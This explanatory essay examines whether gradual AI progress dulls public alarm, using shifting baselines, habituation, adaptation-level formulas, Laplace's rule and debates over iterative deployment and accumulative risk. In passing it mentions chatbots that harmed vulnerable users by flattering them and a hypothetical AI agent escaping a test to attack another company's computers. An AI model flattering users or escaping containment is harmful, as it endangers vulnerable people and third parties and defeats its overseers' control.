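# Shifting baselines and habituation to gradual AI progress

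## What shifting baselines and habituation mean, and how they are applied to AI

In shifting baseline syndrome, people's sense of what is normal gradually moves towards recent conditions, so a long change looks small. The idea comes from fisheries science, and writers have since applied it to many other subjects, including AI. There, the argument is roughly that companies release slightly better systems every few weeks, each new ability soon feels ordinary, and people end up less alarmed than if the whole change had arrived in one day. Habituation, a related concept from psychology, is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. The two are easily confused with each other and with the old story about a frog in slowly heating water.

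Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for Why We So Often Don’t Notice Long-Term—and Worrisome—Trends* recounts that in 1995 the marine biologist Daniel Pauly described how many of his colleagues in fisheries science judged the health of a fish population against data from the start of their own careers, rather than historic accounts from before industrial fishing. The baseline, the state of things a person takes as normal and compares new events with, therefore moved with each new cohort of scientists.

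Suppose a fish stock falls from 100 to 50 during one scientist's career, from 50 to 25 during her successor's, and from 25 to 12.5 during a third scientist's. The stock has lost seven-eighths of its original size, yet none of them has seen it fall by more than half. Pauly called the outcome "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species". Fish that had once been abundant came to look as if they had always been scarce, and when a scarce species died out, the loss seemed minor.

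A recent baseline can also make a recovery look more complete. The United States had only about 20 whooping cranes in the 1940s and has an estimated 600 today, a thirtyfold rise that conservationists celebrate. But Pacific Standard points out that there were thought to be 1,500 in the late 1800s, and many more before that, so the population is still less than half its size in the late 1800s. Both comparisons are accurate, but the recent one becomes a problem when people make it without realizing they have chosen a baseline.

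Later researchers have mostly treated the syndrome as a change between generations. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* describes it as a persistent downgrading of perceived normal conditions with each generation, and adds that there is little empirical evidence for it despite its fame. Conservation researchers call this version generational amnesia: younger people never learn what older people saw. They also recognise personal amnesia, in which people forget how things were before a change they lived through. A looser use of the term covers people who remember the past but have stopped comparing the present with it. Most adults who use AI systems today were already adults when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generational amnesia can explain very little about them. If their baseline has moved, it is because they have forgotten what earlier systems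 were like or stopped comparing current ones with them.

### The frog in the pot

In the popular story, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that slowly warms stays and dies. People have used the story to warn about détente with the Soviet Union, the erosion of civil liberties and climate change. It illustrates what can be called the boiling-frog claim, that people respond less to a danger that grows in small steps than to the same danger arriving all at once.

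The boiling frog story does have some experiments behind it. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed sat still, but an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C. Three years later, Heinzmann heated a normal frog much more slowly, from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes, and reported that it made no attempt to escape. Carl Fratscher slowed the heating further in 1875. Two intact frogs stayed put for about two and a quarter hours as the water warmed from 20 °C to 38 °C in one case and to 36.5 °C in the other, and they eventually stopped breathing. In another run, Fratscher enlarged the flame partway through, warming the water by three degrees in five minutes, and that frog became agitated and tried to escape. William Thompson Sedgwick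 compared these results in 1888 and attributed the disagreement to the speed of heating.

Modern biologists nonetheless reject the story. Boiling water kills a frog before it can jump, contrary to the first half. As for the second half, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, placed young bullfrogs one at a time in a dry metal container with a half-open lid and warmed it at rates between 0.17 °C and 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate had no detectable effect on when they left. That temperature was just below the 36.8 °C average at which other fully hydrated frogs in the study lost the ability to turn themselves over. Of 15 frogs dried out to 80% of their full weight, eight never left, and died.

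Some doubt remains about very slow heating. Heinzmann's average rate, about 0.18 °C a minute, falls within the range that Guevara-Molina and colleagues covered. Fratscher's, at roughly 0.12 to 0.13 °C a minute, falls just below it, and his frogs sat in water. *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a later study of treefrog embryos, notes that biologists know much less about how warming rates affect the point at which an animal chooses to leave than about how they affect the point at which its body fails. The popular story is false for a healthy frog with a way out, at any heating rate modern researchers have tried. Experiments on frogs cannot settle whether the boiling-frog claim holds for people.

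### What habituation is

Habituation has a stricter meaning than "getting used to it". The standard definition is "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" and that is not caused by tired senses or muscles. Rankin and colleagues updated this definition in 2009, and *Habituation to pain* repeats it. Earlier scientists used "fatigue" as a name for habituation, and the modern definition is partly meant to separate the two. An animal may respond less because a loud noise has dulled its hearing or because its leg is too tired to kick, but in neither case has it learned to ignore anything.

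Researchers recognise habituation by a set of marks, several of which *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* lists:

- The response declines with repetition until it levels off.
- It partly recovers if the stimulus stops for a while.
- After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the decline comes faster or goes deeper.
- Short gaps between stimuli produce a quick decline that does not last well, while longer gaps produce a slower and more durable one.
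- Weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones.

These characteristics make habituation testable. If worry about AI habituates in the strict sense, some of it should return after a few months without releases, even if nobody has learned anything new.

A person who has never heard of a new AI model won't react to it, which can look like habituation. But no earlier reaction has weakened, and the remedy would be to tell them about the model.

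Habituation is harder to separate from learning that something is harmless. Psychologists have traditionally classed habituation as non-associative learning, meaning that the animal does not connect the stimulus with anything else and only features such as its strength and frequency matter. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation is sometimes specific to the setting in which it took place, so the animal has apparently learned a connection. The boundary is therefore a little blurred even in simple cases, but there is still a usable difference for human worries. A habituated reaction tends to return after a pause, whereas a belief that something is safe should last until contrary evidence turns up. The belief may also be right. Someone who has used chatbots every day for three years without mishap has some reason to worry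 less about those chatbots, but much less reason to relax about a new system that can do things the old ones could not.

Habituation also fits AI progress rather awkwardly. Laboratory studies repeat the same stimulus, whereas each new AI model is supposed to be stronger than the last, and strong stimuli resist habituation. The announcements do repeat almost unchanged, with a company saying that its new model is its best yet and showing a chart. People could easily habituate to these announcements and stop reading them without changing their minds about how capable or dangerous the systems are.

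### The claim about AI

Some writers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where effort does the most good, have argued that society may no longer be able to hear a warning about AI because the advances now come so close together. The argument rests on four premises:

1. AI capability grows in steps that each look small.
2. After each step people's baseline moves up to the new level.
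3. Alarm depends on the gap between the new system and the baseline, and hardly at all on how capable the system is in absolute terms.
4. Weak alarm leads to a weak response from the public, from companies and from governments.

If all four hold, AI could go from harmless to dangerous without people ever feeling alarmed enough to act. If any one fails, the conclusion no longer follows. People might get used to each new system and still grow more worried every year, because they are watching the level and not the gap. Or people might be very alarmed, but governments might do little for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind a rival.

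The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 contrasts with gradual progress because it made a deep impression on the American public. Most Americans had been vaguely aware of the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the test of an intercontinental missile that August, but none of these had affected them as deeply. Within a year of the launch, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act and put large sums into schooling and science. On this view, AI had comparable moments when AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat a world champion in 2016 and when ChatGPT was launched, but none of the monthly improvements since then has been as easy for the public to recognise.

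Sputnik only partly supports the claim. The missile test two months earlier was also sudden, and it bore more directly on whether the Soviet Union could strike American cities. If the size of the step determined the level of alarm, the missile should have caused at least as much. Anyone could look for the satellite as it passed overhead, so visibility may have mattered more than suddenness. The United States also responded by racing the Soviet Union. Alarm about AI could likewise lead a government to speed up, so the Sputnik case does not support seeking more alarm as a way to get more caution.

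OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also expects people to adjust to gradual progress, but it sees this as a benefit. It argues that its version of gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment, lets people and institutions adjust to each system before a stronger one arrives. The two sides disagree about whether people who have adjusted are better prepared or only calmer.

### How small are the steps?

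The premise that AI capability grows in small steps looks right by the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 the rise has been close to steady, at about 14 points a year. The model in first place changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026, which works out to roughly two points per change, a small step compared with the total rise of 41.

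Progress on single tests, by contrast, can come in large steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. By late July the top score was 30%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that included memory features designed by OpenAI.

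Both pictures can be true at once because a single test has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that a model with capability *C* solves a task of difficulty *D* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*)).

If capability rises in equal steps of two units, from four units below the task's difficulty to four units above it, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps each add 38 percentage points, while the first and last each add only 10. An index that pools many tests of different difficulty smooths out these jumps, because some tests are near 0%, some are in the steep part of the curve and others are near 100%. The formula is a simplification, and progress on ARC-AGI-3 may have other causes, including work aimed specifically at that test. Still, it explains why someone using correct figures can describe the same period of progress as either gradual or a series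 of jumps.

The premise that AI progress is gradual holds for a broad average of tasks but fails for many individual ones, and almost nobody experiences the average. A translator notices the year machines get good at translating her kind of text. An accountant may notice nothing until one of his chores is automated, and then the change looks abrupt to him.

How gradual progress seems also depends on how often a person tries new models. Someone who tried GPT-4 when it came out and used no other model until GPT-5 saw a rise of 24 index points all at once. If small steps do dull alarm, the effect should be strongest in people who follow AI most closely, including those who build it, and weakest in those who check in every year or two.

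### Where the comparison with fisheries strains

AI has changed within a few years, so the people who saw its earlier state are still alive, whereas fish stocks decline over several human lifetimes. AI's past is also better documented. Nobody systematically surveyed the sea before industrial fishing, so researchers have to piece together the old baseline from scattered accounts. The test scores of old AI models are published and some of the models still run, so anyone who doubts that much has changed since 2023 can check in an afternoon.

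That is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Companies withdraw old models from their products, so ordinary users often cannot repeat the comparison. A record also helps only people who consult it. Pauly's colleagues had the historic accounts too, but they kept using the figures from their early careers.

Fisheries and AI also differ in whether the change is itself a harm. In fisheries, the decline in fish is the harm, and a lower baseline makes it look smaller. A fisheries scientist who learns the true size of the original stock therefore learns how much has been lost. In AI, the change is an increase in capability, which may lead to harm, great benefit, or both. A person could know exactly how far AI has come since 2019 and still not be alarmed, because they think the systems are safe, and no correction of their baseline would change that.

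Baselines in AI can also be set by expectations of future progress. Fishermen were not promised extraordinary catches, but AI companies advertise what is coming, and a user may compare a new model with what the advertising led her to expect. If the model falls short, she may be disappointed even though it is better than anything she has used before. To an observer, her reaction looks the same as that of someone who has become used to the last release. But the two users might react differently to later developments, since a person who expected more may be quite ready to believe in dangerous systems.

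### Expectations, attention, alarm and action

That user's shrug is evidence of what she expected, not of how worried she is. People who argue loosely about AI often confuse the two. Four quantities need to be kept separate.

*Expectations* are what people think AI can do, or what they count as good enough. When these change, people have recalibrated, which alone implies nothing about how worried they are. One example is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *Attention* is whether people notice a new model at all, and whether they can tell it from the old one. *Alarm* is worry about harm from AI, which researchers measure by asking people how concerned they are or how likely they think a disaster is. *Action* is what people and organisations do, from changing a career plan to delaying a product or passing a law. An organisation's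 conduct can slip without any change in its members' stated worries. This can happen in what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance, where an organisation comes to accept breaches of its own safety norms because earlier breaches did no visible harm.

A hypothetical programmer was astonished in 2023 when a chatbot wrote a working function for her. By 2026 her expectations have risen a great deal, and she gives it whole features to write and complains when it gets one wrong. Her attention has fallen, and she no longer reads about new releases. But she is more alarmed than she was in 2023, both about her job and about what such systems might do in the wrong hands. She hasn't acted on these worries because she has a mortgage and doesn't know what would help. A researcher who looked only at her reaction to a new model would conclude that she was complacent, while one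 who asked how worried she was would conclude the opposite.

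## What theory predicts when AI improves in small steps

If alarm depends on the gap between a new AI system and people's baseline, it also depends on how that baseline moves. Adaptation-level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson worked on from the 1930s to the 1970s, describes this movement. Helson began with colour vision. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces the idea from there into the psychology of behaviour and eventually into economics.

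### Adaptation-level theory

Helson's adaptation level is the level of a stimulus that provokes no reaction either way. An office worker may find a box heavy that a furniture mover finds light, because the mover has been lifting heavier ones all week. If the office worker became a mover, her adaptation level would rise and the same box would begin to feel light. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, note that Helson first tested the theory on perception but argued that it applied to other experiences too.

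In the simplest version, the baseline is an average of everything a person has experienced, so a fancy dinner last year counts for as much as one last week. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, object that recent events surely matter more, and they set out a widely used formula that allows for this:

new baseline = *a* × (last level) + (1 − *a*) × (last baseline)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is how fast people adapt. At 1, people compare each thing only with the one just before it. At 0, the baseline never moves. People's reaction depends on the current level minus the baseline.

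In one of Frederick and Loewenstein's examples, *a* is 0.5 and a salesman has been selling three encyclopedias a day. On Tuesday he sells five, two more than his baseline, and is pleased. He sells 12 on Wednesday and four on Thursday, which leaves his baseline at six. On Friday he sells five again, but the number that pleased him on Tuesday now disappoints him. If he keeps selling five a day, his baseline drifts back down, and by Sunday he hardly minds.

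Adaptation is common but often incomplete. Psychologists once believed that happiness returned to the same level after almost any event, and they often cited a 1978 comparison of 22 lottery winners, 29 paralysed accident victims and 22 other people. The winners were not significantly happier than this last group. But Luhmann and Intelisano point out that the accident victims were less happy by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and that nobody had measured any of the groups beforehand. Studies that followed the same people for years have since found lasting changes in life satisfaction in about a fifth of them. This evidence concerns happiness, and fear may not follow the same pattern.

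### A worked example with AI

Applying the formula to AI takes only a few invented numbers, so what follows is an illustration and not an estimate. Let *C* be the capability of the best AI system and *B* the public's baseline. At each release *C* rises by *g* points, while *B* moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the previous level of *C*. The gap between them, *C* − *B*, then changes like this:

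new gap = (1 − *a*) × (old gap) + *g*

The gap grows until the baseline rises as much as *C* does at each release. This happens when *a* times the gap equals *g*, so the gap settles at *g*/*a*, however high *C* climbs.

With *a* = 0.5, *g* = 2 and no gap at the start, the gap after successive releases is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4. If people become alarmed only when the gap exceeds 10, nobody is ever alarmed, even though capability has risen by 20 points after ten releases and by 2,000 after a thousand. If the first 20 points had arrived in one release, the gap would have been 20 and everyone would have been alarmed, which is the contrast the boiling-frog claim describes.

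The steps don't have to be tiny to avoid alarm. If a company splits the 20 points into three equal releases, the gap peaks at about 11.7 and people are still alarmed, but with four, it peaks at 9.4 and they aren't. The alarm from a single jump also fades quickly. If capability stops rising after the jump, the gap of 20 falls to 10 at the next step and to 5 at the one after.

### What the result depends on

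The gap settles because the formula gives the distant past almost no weight. If the baseline were a plain average of every level a person had experienced, it would rise only half as fast as capability. With the same two-point steps, the gap would pass 10 at the tenth release and keep growing. Some people do have long memories like this. Frederick and Loewenstein mention Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in the 1917 revolution. The émigrés' memoirs suggest that they felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing their circumstances with what they had owned before. A person who vividly remembers her first conversation with a chatbot may likewise keep it as her baseline for years.

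People may also adapt to good things faster than to bad ones, as Loewenstein proposed in separate work with Michal Strahilevitz. A user might get used to AI's usefulness at a speed of 0.5 but to its dangers at only 0.1. With two-point steps, the gap that drives her excitement never exceeds 4, while the gap that drives her worry rises toward 20 and passes 10 at the seventh release. She would look bored by new models while growing steadily more afraid of them, like the programmer who had stopped reading about releases.

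Constant step size is also an assumption. If capability instead grows by a fixed percentage *r* at each release, the gap approaches a fixed share of capability, *r*/(*r* + *a*). The gap then grows with capability, so small steps only delay alarm. At 10% a release and *a* = 0.5, that share is one-sixth, and starting from a capability of 10, the gap passes the alarm threshold at the nineteenth release.

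But people may judge in ratios. An extra kilogram is easier to notice in a light bag than in a heavy suitcase. Luhmann and Intelisano describe Helson's own baseline as a weighted geometric mean, a kind of average in which equal ratios count as equal steps. If people react to how many times better a new system is than their baseline, growth of 10% a release keeps that ratio at about 1.2 indefinitely, and the theory again predicts that they will stay calm.

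We can't tell from theory alone which case applies to AI, partly because the answer depends on the scale used to measure progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year. In the logistic formula used earlier to explain sudden jumps in test scores, each two-unit step in capability multiplies the odds of solving a given task by about 7.4. The same progress can therefore be called steady or exponential, depending on whether one measures capability or the odds of success.

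Alarm might also depend slightly on the level of capability. Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant to the formula for experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant whatever the baseline, since even an average pizza tastes good. For a danger that grows with capability, the added term would have to grow too. If people's alarm equals the gap plus one-tenth of capability, it passes 10 shortly after the thirtieth release, even though the gap never exceeds 4. Even slight concern about how powerful the systems are is therefore enough to make the boiling-frog claim fail eventually, though alarm that takes thirty releases to build may come too late.

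Expectations could have the opposite effect. Frederick and Loewenstein call adaptation to future events "feedforward", and cite research in which the income people called sufficient depended partly on what they expected to earn later. If the public already expects AI to improve by two points, its baseline rises before the release, and a two-point improvement barely exceeds it. A one-point improvement then feels like a step backwards.

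Some evidence for feedforward comes from rats. Researchers gave them slowly increasing doses of heroin until they tolerated amounts that would have killed them at the start. The same dose was often fatal when the rats received it at an unexpected time or in a new place. Drug tolerance differs greatly from public opinion, but the result raises the possibility that habituation to AI also depends on context, which the simple formula leaves out. People might react calmly to a new hacking ability in a product launch but be horrified when the same ability is used to shut down a hospital.

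In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a rival theory that people judge a thing by where it falls in the range of what they have known and by its rank within that range, rather than by its distance from an average. Suppose a salesman earns $0, $95, $100 and $100 on his first four days and $90 on the fifth. The $90 looks good against the range, whose midpoint is $50, but bad by rank, because he earned more on three of the four earlier days. A new AI model that beats all earlier ones is at the top of the range and first in rank, whether it is slightly or vastly better. The theory therefore predicts that people will find each new leading model just as impressive after a small step as after a large one, and will think less of older models as the range stretches.

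### A moved baseline and a dulled reaction

Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish two processes that weaken a reaction. In the first, the baseline moves. In the second, desensitization, people react less to differences of every size.

They illustrate the first with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. When he arrives, he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once he has adapted, he is less unhappy, but he also cares more about the difference and will work harder to get the larger cell. A desensitized prisoner would also be less unhappy, but he wouldn't care which cell he had.

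Whether the public's baseline has moved or the public has become desensitized affects how people respond when a large, sudden jump in AI follows years of small steps. If the baseline has moved, people still react to a jump as strongly as before, so a jump of 20 points alarms them. If they are desensitized and react at 40% of their old strength, the same jump feels the way a jump of 8 points once did, and they stay calm. Writers who warn that society has become numb to AI usually mean desensitization, but their evidence, such as people shrugging at the latest model, fits a moved baseline equally well.

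Repetition can also make a reaction stronger, which psychologists call sensitization. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, argue that the public may be experiencing something like habituation and sensitization at once. They write that nuanced conversation with a machine has already "ceased to seem remarkable", yet the pace of change may leave people disoriented, with a persistent sense of being on the threshold of something huge. They also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that reactions differ by age. Older people grew up with a firm distinction between persons and machines, so those who do change their minds about AI may find it more unsettling than younger people, whose views have less to change.

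### How often companies release

In the worked example the baseline moves once per release, which makes the calendar irrelevant. It is more realistic for people to get used to a system as the weeks go by, and then the frequency of releases matters. Suppose that the baseline closes the gap at a rate of 2 a year, which means that with no new releases about 86% of any gap disappears within a year. Let *P* be the total progress made in a year, divided equally among *n* releases. Once the pattern has settled, the gap is largest just after each release, when it equals

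(*P*/*n*) / (1 − e^(−2/*n*)).

| Releases a year | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16*P* | 0.16*P* | 0.50*P* |
| 4 | 0.64*P* | 0.39*P* | 0.50*P* |
| 12 | 0.54*P* | 0.46*P* | 0.50*P* |

For the same amount of progress, monthly releases cut the largest gap by more than half compared with one release a year. If people become alarmed when the gap exceeds *P*, every annual release will alarm them but monthly releases never will.

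The average gap, however, is the same in every row. Over a full year the baseline has to rise by *P* to keep pace with capability, and at a catch-up rate of 2 that requires an average gap of half of *P*. Release frequency therefore matters if alarm depends on moments of shock, but not if worry builds up from the gap people live with day to day. Most of the reduction in the largest gap comes from the first few divisions of the year's progress. A company that already releases every month would raise the largest gap only from 0.54*P* to 0.64*P* by moving to one release a quarter.

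By the same arithmetic, the largest gap is about 2*P* for someone who tries the newest model only once every two years, even if a new model comes out every month.

### When falling alarm is learning

Someone who worries less about AI after years of harmless releases may simply have learned from experience. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how fast such learning should go. Imagine a person who has no idea how likely an AI release is to cause serious harm, and who therefore treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each harmless release makes the high probabilities less plausible. After *n* harmless releases and no harmful ones, her estimate for the next one should be

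1 / (*n* + 2).

An observer's estimate of the chance that the next release will be harmful starts at one-half, falls to about 8% after ten harmless releases and reaches 1% after 98. Others may think she has just grown used to a rising danger, but she is reasoning correctly from her own assumptions.

How far the estimate falls depends heavily on where a person starts. Someone who first estimated 1%, and held that estimate about as firmly as if she had watched 98 harmless releases, should move only to about 0.8% after 20 more. Laplace's beginner would drop from 50% to 4.5% after the same 20 releases. People who always thought a disaster was unlikely in any given release, but would be terrible if it came, therefore have little reason to worry less after a run of harmless ones.

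A low risk from the next release can also add up to a high risk over many. After 20 harmless releases, Laplace's rule gives a 4.5% chance that the next one causes harm but a 49% chance that at least one of the next 20 does. The estimate also depends on how progress is divided into releases. If a company puts out a year's progress in one harmless release, the beginner's estimate for the next release falls to one in three. If it splits the same progress into twelve harmless releases, the estimate falls to one in fourteen, although there is no extra evidence about what the technology can do. People who consider only the next release will therefore find frequent releases more reassuring than they should.

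More fundamentally, Laplace's rule works only when each release carries the same unknown chance of harm, just as each toss of a bent coin has the same unknown chance of landing heads. The philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in 1912 with a chicken that a farmer feeds every morning until the day he wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule, each feeding lowers the chicken's estimate of its danger, so the estimate is lowest on the morning it dies. Each feeding also brings that morning closer, because the farmer is fattening the chicken.

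Each new AI system can do more than the last, so a long run of harmless chatbots may only show that chatbots are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that systems are harmless below some capability threshold and dangerous above it, that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that capability rises by two points with each release.

| Harmless releases so far | Risk of the next by Laplace's rule | Risk of the next with a hidden critical point |
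|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 10% |
| 45 | 2.1% | 20% |

If there is a hidden critical point, each harmless release uses up some of the safe range, so the risk of the next one rises. The risk rises steeply in the last two rows because we assumed that the critical point lies below 100. Under other assumptions, the risk would stay constant or even fall. But none of them would justify treating a record of weak systems as good evidence about strong ones, as Laplace's rule does.

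Even when releases are alike, people can learn only from harm they can see. If nobody traces a fraud to the model used to commit it, the public will count that model's release as harmless. Organisations, including AI companies, can be falsely reassured in the same way by their own near misses.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release, and the reply

OpenAI wants society to adjust to one system at a time so that people can write rules for each while the stakes are still fairly low. It also argues that real use exposes problems that laboratory testing misses. If the company held everything back until it had a very powerful system, society would have to adjust all at once.

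The worked example also fits OpenAI's argument if *B* stands for society's defences, such as secure software, trained staff and working regulations, instead of its sense of what is normal. If those defences close a fraction *a* of the shortfall at each step, the shortfall stays at *g*/*a*, however powerful AI becomes. A small, stable gap is the goal in OpenAI's argument, because society has kept up, but it is the danger in the boiling-frog claim, because people stop noticing.

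So both sides could accept the same equation and disagree about what is catching up. Quite possibly people's feelings and society's defences are both catching up, at different speeds. If people get used to AI at a speed of 0.5 while defences improve at 0.1, then with two-point steps the felt gap settles at 4 and the shortfall in defences at 20. Everyone would feel adjusted even though the shortfall in defences was five times the felt gap.

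Critics of gradual release reply that somebody has to pay for better defences, and legislators and executives seldom spend money on a problem that worries nobody. If defences improve only while people are alarmed, and small steps never alarm them, gradual release uses up the time it was supposed to provide. OpenAI's best answer is that much preparation doesn't require alarm. A school that has had AI in its classrooms for two years knows things about cheating that it could not have learned from a warning. But problems in a classroom become visible fairly quickly, and people learn much less from using a chatbot about a risk that no released system has yet shown.

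### Slow spread and ordinary adaptation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capability is the right thing to watch. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates progress into three stages: inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

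In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the core argument that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. Employers, courts, regulators and users can each intervene between a new capability and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people need not worry so much about how fast capability rises, even if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

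A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be harmful or unpredictable. They point out that the harm some chatbots did by flattering vulnerable users surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. Because the social effects of a technology are hard to foresee, they want institutions that can respond and recover quickly, an approach they call resilience. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

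If AI spreads slowly, even a sudden breakthrough reaches the public gradually. In the worked example, suppose capability jumps by 20 points at once, but AI's effect on daily life closes only a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. People then experience steps of 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and with a baseline that adapts at 0.5, the gap peaks at about 3. Narayanan and Kapoor would regard this slow arrival as time to adapt, while a believer in the boiling-frog claim would see it as another reason why alarm never builds.

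This account is convincing where harm is local and visible. A court can punish a lawyer who files invented cases even if the public isn't frightened of AI. The account is weaker where a small number of users, or a system still under test, could do great damage. An AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers can do harm before any customer adopts it.

### Harm that accumulates

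Small, local and slow AI harms might add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the usual picture, which the philosopher Toby Ord has defended explicitly, of a single decisive event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, misinformation, fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs each weaken the systems that a society relies on to recover from trouble, and the damage in one system spreads to others. Eventually a modest shock, of a kind society used to survive, starts a chain of failures it can't reverse.

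A second example shows why such a collapse would be hard to predict. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100, AI-related damage removes three points a year, and a shock of size 40 strikes every year. The society survives the first 20 years. In the twenty-first, its resilience is down to 37, and a shock no larger than the first makes it collapse. An observer using Laplace's rule would have become more confident each year that it would survive.

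*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares the hypothesis to a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2002, in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom thought that such a decline might take a long time, but that early choices could determine whether it happened.

Kasirzadeh calls her accumulative hypothesis a boiling-frog scenario, but it concerns what happens to society rather than whether gradual change alarms people. People could grow more alarmed at every step of the decline and still fail to stop it, because each harm has a different cause and benefits somebody. A weaker sense of alarm would be another reason why nobody responds, but the hypothesis does not depend on it.

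The hypothesis's main weakness is that its critical threshold is left undefined. Kasirzadeh lists ways to set one, including historical precedent, expert consensus and continuous monitoring, but leaves the task to other work. Without a threshold, or at least a measure of resilience, almost any run of bad news can look like support for the hypothesis. The illustration also assumes that society never repairs any damage. If society restored three points a year in the illustration, it would never collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful that institutions can make such repairs.

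### Whether an accident would rouse governments

Many people who worry about AI expect a warning shot, an accident serious enough to force governments to act but not so serious that it is too late. Governments have acted after past shocks, which is somewhat encouraging. At the end of the Second World War, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, proposed a national science foundation with a first budget of $33.5 million, but the new foundation received $3.5 million in its first full year. By 1959, two years after Sputnik, its annual budget was three times its pre-launch level. The Chernobyl explosion led to stricter nuclear safety standards, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States to rebuild its counter-terrorism policy.

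Whether AI would follow this pattern depends partly on which process has occurred. If the public's baseline has only shifted, a visible disaster should still alarm people, though the worked example suggests that governments would have to act before the alarm faded. If people are desensitized, even a serious accident may seem like just another piece of AI news. Someone who applies Laplace's rule should react only mildly, because one harmful release after 20 harmless ones raises her estimate of the next release's risk from 4.5% to about 9%. But if she believes in a hidden critical point, she should conclude from an accident that AI has passed it, and change her mind completely.

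If warning shots also come in small steps, with each AI accident slightly worse than the last, people may come to take accidents for granted as they did the releases. People also fear different things from AI. Some fear for their jobs, others for their children or for human survival, and an accident that confirms one of these fears may not alarm people who hold the others. By contrast, the American public of 1957 had one main fear, and Sputnik confirmed it. An accident could also make governments speed up, as Sputnik did.

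Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, people are less likely to get a useful warning from an accident, because the first event large enough to get everyone's attention may be the one that society can't recover from.

### What data could check

These positions lead to different expectations, though their supporters have not always spelled them out.

| Position | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
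|---|---|---|
| Moved baseline | People rate an unchanged model lower as better ones appear, but a large jump still startles them | Alarm keeps rising through years of small, steady steps |
| Desensitization | Even large jumps draw weaker reactions than they once did | A large jump, late in the series, causes as much alarm as an early one |
| Learning | Worry falls for familiar uses and returns after real harm | Worry falls equally for abilities that nobody has yet used |
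| OpenAI's case | Institutions with early and steady access have better defences and suffer less when a stronger system arrives | People grow familiar with AI while defences stay where they were |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Harm follows how widely people use AI, often years after the capability appears | Serious harm comes from systems that few people use |
| Kasirzadeh | Societies take longer and longer to recover from shocks of the same size | Recovery times hold steady or shorten as AI spreads |
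| Warning shots | Laws and spending jump after a visible accident, far more than after a report containing the same facts | A grave and well-publicised accident changes little |

Votes on frozen models, which stay the same while newer models appear alongside them, can test the prediction in the first row. Polls taken after the AI incidents of 2026 are relevant to the last row. Neither covers the whole boiling-frog claim, and the votes measure people's expectations rather than their alarm.

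Falling worry alone can't distinguish a moved baseline from habituation or learning, since all three would produce it. A long break in releases would help to tell them apart. People whose baseline had moved should react less to the next release than they did before the break, because their baseline catches up with capability in the meantime. In the worked example, the next release opens a gap of only 2, compared with almost 4 after the last release before the break. Habituated people should react more, because the break should revive their reaction, and people who had learned that releases were harmless should react about as they did before.

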